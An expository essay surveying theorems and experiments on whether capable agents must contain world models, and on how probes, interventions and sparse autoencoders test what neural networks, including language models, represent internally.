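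For this game, B is 1 bit. A blind agent could reduce the entropy by that much if the computer picked only 00000 or 11111, with equal probability. The theorem therefore guarantees that an agent needs at least 4 bits of information about the string to reduce the entropy from 5 bits to zero. It guarantees nothing about the agent that sees two bits, because that agent reduces the entropy by only 0.36 bits, which is less than B.

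The information in this theorem is in the agent's action, and the agent doesn't have to store or interpret it. A wire that copies the computer's string into the agent's entry wins the game every time. An agent that enters the string with every bit flipped also has 5 bits of information about it, but never matches it and doesn't reduce the entropy. The post therefore treats mutual information as probably necessary for a world model, but not sufficient.

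## Does competence across many tasks imply a world model?

A wire that copies its input can win a string-matching game every time because the goal never changes. Several theorems since 2024 cover agents that succeed at many goals or in many environments. They describe what an observer could infer about an agent's environment from how well the agent performs. Unlike Wentworth's theorem, they don't assume that the agent keeps its memory as small as possible.

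### Goals and regret

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study an agent that can see the state of its environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can reach any state from any other. Action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). A *world model* is an estimate of all these transition probabilities with a known limit on the error.

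The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. The *depth* of a sequence of such goals is the number of sub-goals in it. A *composite* goal lists several sequences, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can succeed either by repairing a machine in a fixed series of steps or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

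The theorem assumes that for every composite goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible chance is 50%, the agent must succeed at least 45% of the time. The agent must also choose its actions deterministically, but the theorem assumes nothing about its training, design or beliefs.

### Reading a probability from choices

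Suppose a push opens a stiff door with probability p = 0.3, and the door then closes again. An observer who doesn't know p gives a robot the goal of pushing the door ten times. The robot succeeds if it first rings a bell and the door then opens at most k times, or if it first flashes a light and the door then opens more than k times. The robot therefore has to choose between the bell and the light before the first push.

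| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Light |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Light |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Light |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Bell |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Bell |

The observer raises k until the robot switches from light to bell. An optimal robot switches at k = 3, the median number of openings. The median is 3 only if p is between about 0.259 and 0.355, so the observer has learned roughly how stiff the door is without seeing any pushes.

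A robot that isn't optimal may switch at a different but nearby k. With δ = 0.1 this robot must still switch at 3, because ringing the bell at k = 2 would give it only 62% of the best chance. With δ = 0.4 it could switch at 2.

Each push adds two sub-goals, one for the push and one for its result, so N pushes make a goal of depth n = 2N + 1. Richens and colleagues prove that the observer's estimate p̂ satisfies

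|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door, with 100 pushes and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.048. The observer can repeat the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state to recover the whole world model.

The bound allows large relative errors for rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, the permitted error would be about 0.0033, more than three times the true probability. An agent can therefore meet the regret condition while knowing very little about unlikely transitions.

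Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that simpler goals are enough. The agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the probability of success, p, is 0.3, the agent should prefer three failures in a row to one success (0.34 against 0.30), but one success to four failures in a row (0.30 against 0.24). These two choices place p between 0.276 and 0.318. As the runs get longer, the error falls like log n/n, provided δ is less than 1/2.

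### Agents with one-step goals

An agent whose goals concern only the next state need not have a world model. If all actions lead to the same distribution over next states, every choice is optimal, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any transition probability. Richens and colleagues conclude that an optimal policy for one-step goals gives no bound on these probabilities.

Ruling out ties would help only slightly. The agent's choices would then show which of two actions is more likely to open the door, but not how likely either is. Goals with many steps reveal more because they compare different numbers of successes for the same action.

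### Random choices and hidden states

An agent that chooses at random doesn't have a single switching point, so Cifuentes looks for the value of k at which the agent becomes more likely to choose the bell than the light. This requires δ below 1/2, because an agent that always tosses a fair coin between the two succeeds half the time, which is at least half the best possible chance, and its choices reveal nothing. For the door with 100 pushes and δ = 0.1, Cifuentes's bound is 0.074, compared with 0.048 for a deterministic agent.

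The theorem also holds even if all states look the same to the agent. There is no time limit, so a robot that moves at random will eventually reach the door and push it as often as the goal requires. Its chance of success depends only on p and its first action.

Cifuentes calls this result counterintuitive and attributes it to the set-up. The goals refer to hidden states, so the robot can succeed without finding out that it has. If goals referred only to observations and all states looked alike, an optimal agent would not need to know any transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false, because moving at random would no longer be optimal. The theorem doesn't show that the agent keeps a belief state, since the robot can act optimally without tracking where it is.

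### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure that uses runs of successes and failures. Their environment had 20 states and 5 actions, with random transition probabilities and at most five possible results for each action in each state. The agents trained on 500 to 10,000 random steps. The table shows the error in the recovered probabilities, averaged over ten agents.

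| Training steps | Maximum goal depth 10 | Maximum goal depth 50 | Maximum goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

None of the agents met the theorem's premise. Each failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the bound guaranteed nothing. The procedure still worked fairly well for agents with low average regret on deep goals.

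However, these agents learned transition probabilities explicitly and planned with them. The experiment therefore tests whether an observer can recover a model the agents already have, not whether an agent without one would acquire it. The remaining errors at depth 600 may come from the agents' own models. An agent that had tried each action in each state 100 times would misjudge a probability of 0.2 by about 0.03 on average.

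### The role of "every decision problem"

The argument has the same form as Blackwell's, with the environment as the unknown state and the policy in place of the statistic. If two environments have different values of p, then with enough pushes, some k makes the bell clearly better in one and the light clearly better in the other. No policy can do well in both, so an observer can tell from a good policy which environment it suits.

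Each k tests whether p is above roughly k/N. As with the coin posteriors, the thresholds must be in the right places.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, shows that optimal bets at even odds don't generally reveal the probabilities of future observations, because an agent makes the same bet whether an event has probability 0.6 or 0.9. The probabilities can be recovered if the agent also compares each event with K lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced. The mean squared error is then at most 2r + 1/(4K²), where r is the average regret. With ten lotteries and no regret, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05.

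These theorems need no penalty on memory because they give only a lower bound on the agent's information. They also do not describe the agent's uncertainty. Blackwell's agent receives data about an unknown state, while the robot faces a single fixed door and may have learned about it in any way.

### Agents that adapt to changes

One can also vary the environment instead of the goal. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent that solves a decision task robustly must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data. An agent is robust if it keeps its regret low across a sufficiently large set of changes to that process.

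*An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* gives the intuition. To keep utility high when something disturbs its direct causes, an agent must account for how those causes affect utility. The same applies to the causes of those causes, and so on back through everything that influences utility.

Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose two lamps change together at each step, either because the first switches the second or because the second switches the first. Both cases can have the same transition probabilities. An agent that only has to produce a certain pattern of lights needs only those probabilities. But if someone disconnects the first lamp's switch and holds that lamp on, the agent has to know whether the second lamp will follow.

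### When the agent must identify the environment

Both theorems assume that the agent is told which goal or change it faces. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that must work out from its own history which environment it is in. Its actions depend on that history only through a memory, which can be any function of the history.

Their first theorem concerns two environments that share a bottleneck, meaning a state that every near-optimal policy is likely to pass through. At the bottleneck, the good actions in one environment are all bad in the other. Let ρ be the minimum probability of reaching the bottleneck, γ the discount factor, g the loss in value from a bad action there, and ε the agent's largest regret in either environment. If the agent arrives at times t and t′, the total variation distance between its two distributions of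 memory is at least

1 − ε/(ργᵗg) − ε/(ργᵗ′g)

Suppose the agent is certain to reach the bottleneck after five steps in both environments, with γ = 0.9, g = 1 and ε = 0.1.

1. A bad action at the bottleneck costs 0.9⁵, or 0.59, from the agent's starting point. To keep its regret within 0.1, the agent can take a bad action there at most 17% of the time.
2. It therefore chooses an action that suits the first environment at least 83% of the time in the first environment, and at most 17% of the time in the second.
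3. The action depends on the history only through the memory, so the two distributions of memory must be at least 0.66 apart.

The bound gets weaker as the bottleneck gets further away, because discounting reduces the loss from mistakes there. With these numbers, it guarantees nothing when the bottleneck is 16 or more steps away.

The theorem requires much less than a world model. One bit that identifies the environment would be enough, and an agent that keeps its whole history also satisfies the conclusion. Nayebi proves a related result for average regret. Suppose an agent must bet on an event that has a 90% chance after one history and a 10% chance after another. If its memory is the same after both, its regret averaged over the two is at least 0.44.

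### From memory to transition probabilities

Yamin and colleagues' second theorem recovers transition probabilities from the memory, under the further assumption that the memory is enough to predict the value of each action for a set of *probe goals*, which test what happens at the next step. For example, a probe goal might give a reward of 1 if the door is open in the next state and 0 otherwise. The value of a push is then the probability that it opens the door.

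If the memory predicts these values to within ε₁ and the probe goals approximate the chosen tests of the next state to within ε₂, some decoder recovers the results of each action to within 2(ε₁ + ε₂). This error is the largest difference between the recovered and true average results on any chosen test, so a small set of tests describes the environment only coarsely.

This assumption is close to the conclusion, because a memory that can predict how often each action leads to each state contains the transition probabilities almost by definition. Good performance on ordinary goals doesn't guarantee such a memory, since the same action can be best under different transition probabilities.

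### A maze with swapped controls

Yamin and colleagues tested both ideas in ForkWorld, a maze in which a corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent's goal is to reach the end of a given arm. In half the cases the up and down controls are swapped, and the agent isn't told. It can find out only by entering an arm and seeing which way it moves.

After training, the researchers used a linear probe to recover the type of controls from each agent's internal values at the fork. They also trained a decoder to predict the next position from these values and the chosen action. The last column gives the error from always predicting the most common next position. All figures are averages over eight seeds.

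| Agent | Success | Controls recovered on later visits | Decoder error | Error without internal values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Window of recent steps | 88% | 97% | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent, sees positions | 75% | 97% | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent, sees positions and actions | 78% | 100% | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| No memory, told the controls | 100% | Not reported | 0.00 | 0.50 |

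On the first visit to the fork, the probe was right only 48% of the time for every agent, since nothing in the corridor reveals the controls. On later visits, the probe recovered the controls almost perfectly from the agents with memory. The agent without memory did worse than the 50% expected from picking an arm at random. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to conflicting training signals, which often left the agent wandering around the fork.

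The results fit the theorem, but ForkWorld doesn't test it exactly. The theorem measures regret against the best policy for each environment, and that policy goes straight to the correct arm. On the first visit, an agent can't know which control to use, so its regret can't be low enough for the theorem to apply. On later visits, the probe finds the expected difference, but the best policy never makes a later visit, so ForkWorld doesn't meet the theorem's condition that all near-optimal policies reach the bottleneck.

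Success also depends on more than information. A recurrent agent that was told the controls still succeeded only 78% of the time.

### How realistic are the premises?

The regret condition of Richens and colleagues applies to every goal up to a given depth, including the one the agent handles worst. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this is unrealistic because a capable agent usually knows some parts of its environment well and others badly. They prove that for any suboptimal deterministic policy that chooses each action from the current state and goal alone, no single δ below 1 satisfies the condition at every depth.

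The proof doesn't rule out every imperfect agent. A policy of this kind doesn't remember its progress, so it can't push a door on its first visit and pull it on its second. An agent that remembers its progress, falls 1% short on a single goal and is otherwise optimal satisfies the condition with δ = 0.01 at every depth.

Still, small mistakes add up over long goals. Suppose the robot gets back to the door between pushes with 99% reliability, when perfect reliability is possible. Its chance of success falls to 37% of the best possible over 100 returns, and to 0.7% over 500. The error bound for p = 0.3 is then about 0.076 with 100 pushes and 0.25 with 500, so longer goals eventually give a weaker guarantee.

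Average regret is a more realistic measure. An agent that fails completely at one goal in twenty and is otherwise optimal has an average regret of 0.05 but a worst-case δ of 1. Nayebi proves that low average regret on a suitable set of goals still gives a model with low average error, even if the agent chooses at random. But if the average regret is 0.05, the bound on the average error stays above 0.05 however long the goals are, so the model may get some transitions entirely wrong.

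Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition. With goal depth 100 and δ = 0.01, their average bound is 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the general bound of Richens and colleagues. Richens and colleagues also derived a faster rate for small δ. An important limitation of the method is that the auditor must already know the true transition probability, or have a good estimate of it, to decide whether to certify the transition.

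In a 625-state maze, an agent reliably collected a key and opened a door when both lay on certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when the task depended on uncertified ones.

The required goals are also unusual, since few real tasks involve repeating one action hundreds of times and predicting how often it will work. An environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10 million transition probabilities, and the proof uses a separate set of goals for each. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of simple tasks would also be enough, but leave identifying them to future work. Lu and colleagues point out that success on a website often depends on a few steps, such as logging in. Competence at such tasks may require accurate knowledge of little besides those steps.

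### Does the agent use the model?

The theorems place the information in different parts of the agent.

| Result | Where the information is | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | The map from known changes in the environment to policies | A causal model |
| Richens and colleagues | The map from goals to actions | Transition probabilities |
| Cifuentes | The map from goals to probabilities of actions | Transition probabilities |
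| Yamin and colleagues, first theorem | The memory at a bottleneck | Some evidence of which environment it is |
| Yamin and colleagues, second theorem | The memory, if it predicts probe values | The results of each action |

Even if an outsider can recover a model from an agent's policy, the agent may not use one. The robot could look up its first action for each k in a list, as the coin agent looks up its yes-or-no answers in a table, and never calculate with p. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show whether the agent plans with the model, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

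An observer could also recover the wrong model. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly at a set of goals, its behaviour looks competent under some false model of the environment. Behaviour alone therefore can't distinguish a competent agent from one with mistaken beliefs. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the agent succeeds in the real environment. If the agent is instead nearly optimal under its own model, their procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is true.

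Richens and colleagues also conclude that a capable network's activations, the internal values it computes while running, must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of those activations. But the observer recovers the model from the agent's responses to many goals, and the activations computed for one goal need only determine what to do for that goal.

Cifuentes calculates that the number of composite goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a list of answers for every goal would be enormous. An agent with limited memory might therefore have to compute its answers from stored transition probabilities. This is a plausible reason to expect a world model inside the agent, but these theorems do not assume limited memory.

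## Information present and information represented in neural networks

Behaviour can't show whether an agent calculates with a world model, but researchers can also look inside a trained network and record the values that each layer computes, called the layer's *activity*. The statement that a layer "represents" a posterior can mean any of four things:

1. The activity determines the posterior, so inputs with different posteriors never produce the same activity.
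2. A certain kind of decoder, such as a linear function, can read the posterior from the activity.
3. The posterior has a simple layout, for example along a few directions that account for most of the variation in the activity.
4. The network's later computation uses the posterior.

Each of these can be true when the next one is false.

### A copy is sufficient

Suppose a network must output, from three flips of a coin, the probability that the coin is heads-heavy, and its first layer copies the flips as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The copy is sufficient for every decision about the coin, although the layer has calculated nothing. Any invertible layer is also sufficient, even one that encrypts the flips, because the flips can be recovered from its output.

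Language models keep their input in the same sense. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that a standard transformer reaches a different internal state for every prompt, with probability 1 over its random starting weights, and that training preserves this. The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' states as a function of the weights. This function is smooth enough that it must be zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with probability zero. The first case is impossible because some weights give the two prompts different states. In billions of comparisons across six language models, the researchers found no two prompts with the same state.

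A language model's activity therefore determines the posterior for any question that the prompt bears on, even before training, but extracting that posterior can be difficult. Nikolaou and colleagues recover the prompt by trying one candidate token (a word or piece of a word) after another and comparing states, which requires the states at every position. They leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise notes that the problem has a single correct answer and that the difficulty is in computing it.

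### What a probe can show

A probe that recovers the posterior from a representation shows that a decoder of its kind can read it. A failed probe is weaker evidence, because another decoder might succeed. For example, a representation that copies two bits determines their parity but gives a logistic probe no V-information about that parity. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also warns that linear probes can miss structure that nonlinear ones would recover.

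A probe can predict a quantity well even when the representation only copies the input. Researchers often report R², the share of the quantity's variation that the probe's predictions account for. For the copied coin flips, a linear probe would predict the posterior with an R² of 28/29, or about 0.97, because the posterior rises almost in a straight line with the number of heads.

A flexible probe may also learn the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a *control task*, whose labels are random, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points,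 so its success may be weak evidence about the network. When Hewitt and Liang probed for parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as larger neural-network probes and more selective.

A control task doesn't show whether training made the information readable, because it may already have been readable from the input. Fitting the same probe to an untrained network tests this. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applied the test to a network that designs molecules. A probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one.

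A model may also fail to use information that a probe can read. *FactoryBench* (2026) tests how well models understand industrial machines. A probe on a trained model detected faults with a score of 0.83, no better than a probe on an untrained network (0.84). The model's own answers scored 0.37, worse than chance.

### Readable without a simple layout

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth quantity from a large enough set of random features. They therefore also run the regression in reverse to measure how much of the activity a linear function of the quantity accounts for.

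A simulation passed two hidden factors through a fixed random transformation and fed the result to networks with 1,024 output features. Some of the networks were trained with *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights.

| Network | R² for factors, predicted from activity | R² for activity, predicted from factors |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | About 1 | About 0.2 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
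| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |

A linear probe does not distinguish these networks. In the last network, almost all of the activity lies on a plane with the two factors as its coordinates. In the untrained network, the factors are a small part of a much larger curved structure. Six pretrained vision models fell between the two, with more structure than a random network but far from a plane. The reverse test is also limited, because it gives a low score even to a network that faithfully encodes a factor along a curve.

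### Why behaviour can't settle the internal form

Any network can be given an extra unit that holds the exact posterior but has outgoing weights of zero. The posterior is then readable and simply laid out, and if the unit's values are large enough, it accounts for most of the variation in the layer. But the rest of the network doesn't use it, so every output stays the same.

The coordinates that a network does use can change just as freely. Suppose a layer has activity h and the rest of the network computes g(h). Replace h with φ(h), where φ is any invertible function, and let the next step undo φ first. The output is

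g(φ⁻¹(φ(h))) = g(h)

as before. A network for the coin could hold the posterior, the count of heads or an encrypted version of either, and give identical answers to every input. If φ is linear, the next layer's weights can absorb the inverse, so the change doesn't even need an extra step.

For the same reason, a world model recovered from behaviour doesn't show how the network stores it.

### Changing the activity

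Researchers test whether later computation uses a posterior by changing the network's activity and observing the output. *Patching* replaces some of the activity with the values it has for a different input, and *steering* adds a chosen vector to it. If a coin network has seen two heads, a researcher could shift its activity along the direction that a probe associates with the posterior until it reaches the value for three heads. If the network uses that direction in the expected way, its answer should move from 3/4 to 27/28. Changing the unused extra unit would not affect the answer.

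*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies robot-control networks, adds a test between probing and steering. It checks whether a probe still works, without retraining, after a controlled change to the inputs. A probe that relied on an accidental correlation would probably fail.

An intervention must be narrow to be informative. Replacing a layer's entire activity with its activity on another input will usually change the output, whatever form the information takes. Even a narrow change may affect the output through some other quantity that varies with the posterior.

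### Belief states in a transformer

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) began a line of work that looks for posteriors in networks trained to predict sequences. The sequences were generated by *hidden Markov models*, in which a hidden state changes at random and emits a visible symbol at each step. A hidden Markov model is a POMDP without actions or rewards, and an observer's belief state is defined the same way in both.

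The simplest example repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle and sees 01 knows that the random bit comes next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after 10, because the observer doesn't know which of the two symbols was the random bit. If the next symbol is 0, the sequence 010 must continue with 0, while 100 must continue with 1. An observer who treated 01 and 10 alike would predict the next symbol just as well but would make avoidable errors on the one after it.

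For their main test, Shai and colleagues used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the symbols A, B and C. A belief state is then three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle, or *simplex*. Each symbol moves the point according to a fixed rule, and the points an observer can reach form a fractal.

The researchers predicted that a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol would contain this fractal. They recorded the *residual stream*, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, which had 64 entries at each position. They then calculated the correct belief for each input and fitted a linear map from activity to belief, which reproduced the fractal.

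Three checks suggest that the fit didn't create the pattern. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so the untrained network didn't already have it in this form. It also appeared in the 80% of the data that the researchers left out of one fit. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the best linear map sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

Mess3 can't show whether the network represents more than next-symbol probabilities, because beliefs and next-symbol probabilities are linear functions of each other in this process. A second process emits two random bits and then their parity. It has 36 possible belief states, many with the same next-symbol probabilities. The full belief geometry was present only in all the layers together, not in any single layer. Distances between the network's representations of the beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs with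 an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol probabilities.

### What next-token training predicts

Log loss is strictly proper, so a model with the lowest possible loss must output the correct probabilities for the next token, and its final activity must determine them. As with the arrow in the corridor, a recurrent network's memory must also separate any two histories that lead to different futures, such as 01 and 10 in the cycle.

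A transformer can look back at earlier positions, so the argument doesn't apply to any single position. Shai and colleagues use it to motivate the hypothesis that all the information needed to predict the future is present across the layers at each position. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), a follow-up, describes their result more strongly, as showing that transformers that minimize the loss must represent the entire future distribution. The theorem Shai and colleagues cite covers only recurrent networks.

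A language model's activity determines everything in the prompt, so the surprising part of the finding is the linear layout of beliefs, which the loss doesn't require. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. It solves the parity process perfectly without a linear layout of the beliefs.

The network's final step doesn't favour such a layout either. It calculates the logarithms of the token probabilities, up to a shared constant, as a linear function of the last layer's activity. Next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief, but their logarithms generally aren't. For example, in three coin flips, each additional head raises the log-odds that the coin is the heads-heavy one by the same amount, but raises the probability by different amounts.

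The loss alone therefore can't explain the geometry. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) points out that two contexts with nearby beliefs must lead to similar predictions about the whole future. This could make it convenient for a network to give them similar activity, but doesn't prove that it will. The simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues suggests that weight decay also has an influence, since it changed the geometry without changing how well a linear probe could read the factors.

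### Unfamiliar processes in large language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, extended the test to six open-weight language models not trained on these processes. They prompted each one with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. To predict well, a language model has to infer the process from the prompt and track its hidden state.

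Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. The researchers then tested how well the correct next-token probabilities alone predict the beliefs. For two of the four families of processes, the models' activity predicted the beliefs better, so it contained information beyond the next-token prediction. The result was mixed for a third family. They found no difference for the fourth, Mess3, as theory predicts.

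Next, they inserted a different belief by altering the part of the activity that carried the belief at the last ten positions. The models' predictions moved to those implied by the inserted belief, and were often about as accurate for it as the unaltered models' predictions had been for the original belief. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

These interventions show that later computation uses something in the belief directions. But next-token probabilities are part of the belief, and they may account for the whole effect. Balcells and colleagues also changed beliefs without changing the next-token probabilities. The change carried through to later layers, but they couldn't establish whether it affected predictions beyond the next token. Part of the probes' success also comes from recent letters. In three of the four families, the probes did surprisingly well even on sequences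 with no structure beyond neighbouring letters.

In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), transformers trained on sequences from two interacting agents also developed separate linear representations of the beliefs about each agent. After the researchers inserted beliefs from another sequence, the transformer predicted that sequence's next token almost as well as it normally predicted the next token of its own input. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) found a coordinate that carries the direction of the evidence about a hidden cause. But *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), which prompted Llama 3.2 with series of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, found that the model's beliefs about the distribution lay on curved surfaces that a linear account may not describe well.

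### Networks without a learned posterior

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) made the missing comparison with untrained networks, using 15 small trained transformers. All 15 had learned to predict sequences from a four-state hidden Markov model almost optimally. Linear probes recovered their beliefs about the hidden state with an R² of 0.93, 0.85 or 0.78, depending on how clearly the symbols revealed that state. The table gives the error of the recovered beliefs, measured as relative entropy.

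| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four symbols only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Moderately | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Barely | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

Training hardly improved the recovery of beliefs, and a probe given only the last four symbols did better than one given the trained network's activity. The networks may still have calculated beliefs, but these probe results are not evidence that they did. In Shai and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the fit improved during training. Whether a belief probe can show anything about learning seems to depend on how much of the belief can be recovered from recent symbols alone.

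In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) object to an earlier argument that networks learn posteriors. Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma had trained a network to estimate a quantity from two noisy cues, frozen its weights, and attached it to a larger network with a third cue. The larger network combined all three cues optimally, which requires information about how reliable the first two are. But Kalburge and Lengyel point out that a "copycat" layer that passes on the first two cues unchanged would work equally well. They use the term *readout fallacy* for inferring that a network computes a posterior because one can be decoded from it.

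A stricter proposed test uses two probes, one for the posterior and one for the raw input. If a layer has replaced its input with a posterior, the first probe should succeed and the second should fail. In networks trained to combine cues, both probes did well, so the networks had rearranged their inputs without compressing them. Recurrent networks that tracked a moving quantity did discard some of their input, but the posterior was harder to decode from them than from a baseline that only copied a window of recent observations. Shrinking the memory from 13 units to 5 didn't produce a compact posterior either.

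These results don't conflict with the theory. Kalburge and Lengyel trained all their networks with squared error, which elicits only the mean, so a network could be optimal without keeping the rest of the posterior. In one cue-combination test, the trained network estimated the mean well but treated every case as equally uncertain. As with Sevetlidis's wide encoders, nothing in the loss penalized extra detail. The stricter test is also too strict for some purposes, because a network can calculate and use a posterior while still keeping the input. Kalburge and Lengyel allow for this with a weaker standard, under which a linear readout has to isolate the posterior, but their networks didn't consistently meet that standard either.

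### Missing information or a poor reading rule

A decision based on a network's activity can turn out badly because the activity lacks the necessary information or because the rule that reads the activity is flawed. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) separates these two causes for a controller that decides whether a language model should help with a request, ask for clarification or refuse.

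The controller sees only a few features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that describes activity as a combination of a small number of active features from a large set. Li and Shen compare four losses on a scale from 0 to 1. In one test, on the model Qwen2.5 with 16 on/off features, they were:

| Controller | Average loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice with full knowledge of the request | 0.338 | |
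| Best possible rule using the features | 0.398 | 0.060 |
| Best rule of a simple linear kind | 0.444 | 0.047 |
| Rule obtained by training | 0.466 | 0.022 |

Li and Shen rounded the increases separately. Better training can remove only the last increase, and a more flexible rule can remove the one before it. The first increase is the *information gap*, and closing it requires different features. If it is zero, the features are decision-sufficient for this loss.

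Two requests to another model, SmolLM2, show how an information gap arises. One asks for help with an acknowledgment, an accessible meeting and a referral, and the other asks for fabricated documents. The same policy applies to both, and the controller's two features are off for both, so it can't distinguish them. Helping has a loss of 0 for the first request and 0.8 for the second. The lowest average loss the controller can achieve is 0.3125, by refusing both. If it could distinguish them, the loss would be 0.05. Across 96 requests with human ratings, the information gap was 0.117 with one autoencoder and 0.108 with another, even though the controller also had the text of the policy.

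Checking requests two at a time can miss a conflict because, as with ties among optimal actions, every pair of three requests may share a best response even though no response is best for all three. Li and Shen prove that with m possible responses, the smallest conflicting group has at most m requests, so checking pairs and triples is enough for the three responses here. They constructed an example of such a triple, but the only candidate they found in natural language did not hold up in new tests.

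A positive gap can arise even when the language model has the information. If the prompt contained the whole request, the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the model's activity distinguishes that request from every other request. The loss would then come from the autoencoder, from selecting features or from reducing each feature to on or off, and Li and Shen's comparison doesn't determine which. A zero gap can also mislead, because with enough features every request in the sample gets its own code, and a lookup table can then make the best choice for each one while being useless on new requests.

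### Different concepts behind the same activity

Training the same autoencoder with a different random seed can produce very different features, even though the features are supposed to correspond to concepts. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) explains when this can happen. In its framework, a model of concepts specifies how often each concept occurs and how likely it is to produce each pattern of activity.

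Suppose a network shows two patterns, u and v, equally often. Here are two models that fit:

| Model | Concept | Frequency | Probability of u | Probability of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | a | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| First | b | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | c | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | d | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

Both models predict u half the time. When v appears, the first model gives a and b a probability of one half each, while the second gives d a probability of 1. We cannot tell which model is right from recorded activity alone, however much we collect.

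The first model is *Blackwell coarser* than the second. A random conversion T turns a into c with probability 2/3 and into d otherwise, and always turns b into d. If Q and Q′ are the concept frequencies in the two models, and K and K′ are their tables from concepts to activity, then

Q′ = TQ and K = K′T

so someone can reproduce the first model by converting its concepts and then applying the second model's table. In general this is a pre-garbling, not the garbling of observations in Blackwell's theorem. The coarser model attributes more of the randomness to the step from concepts to activity, and the other attributes more to the concepts themselves.

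Two models predict the same activity if one is coarser than the other, but they can also do so when neither is coarser. Squires and Ravikumar therefore look for assumptions that leave only one answer. For sparse autoencoders, suppose that activity is a linear function of the concepts, that at most s concepts are active at once, and that the directions of any 2s concepts are linearly independent. Under a further technical condition on the concepts' distribution, the activity then determines the concepts up to their names and scales. Ordinary sparse autoencoders don't guarantee linear independence. Even a unique set of concepts would describe only the activity, so finding out whether the network uses them would still require an intervention.

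### How far the evidence reaches

The belief-state experiments can support the view that training on prediction tends to make posteriors explicit. The loss rewarded only correct predictions, yet linear maps recovered a fractal that theory had specified in advance. Similar geometry appeared in recurrent networks and in large language models given new processes, and changing it changed their predictions. A hand-built alternative exists for the parity process, but training didn't produce it.

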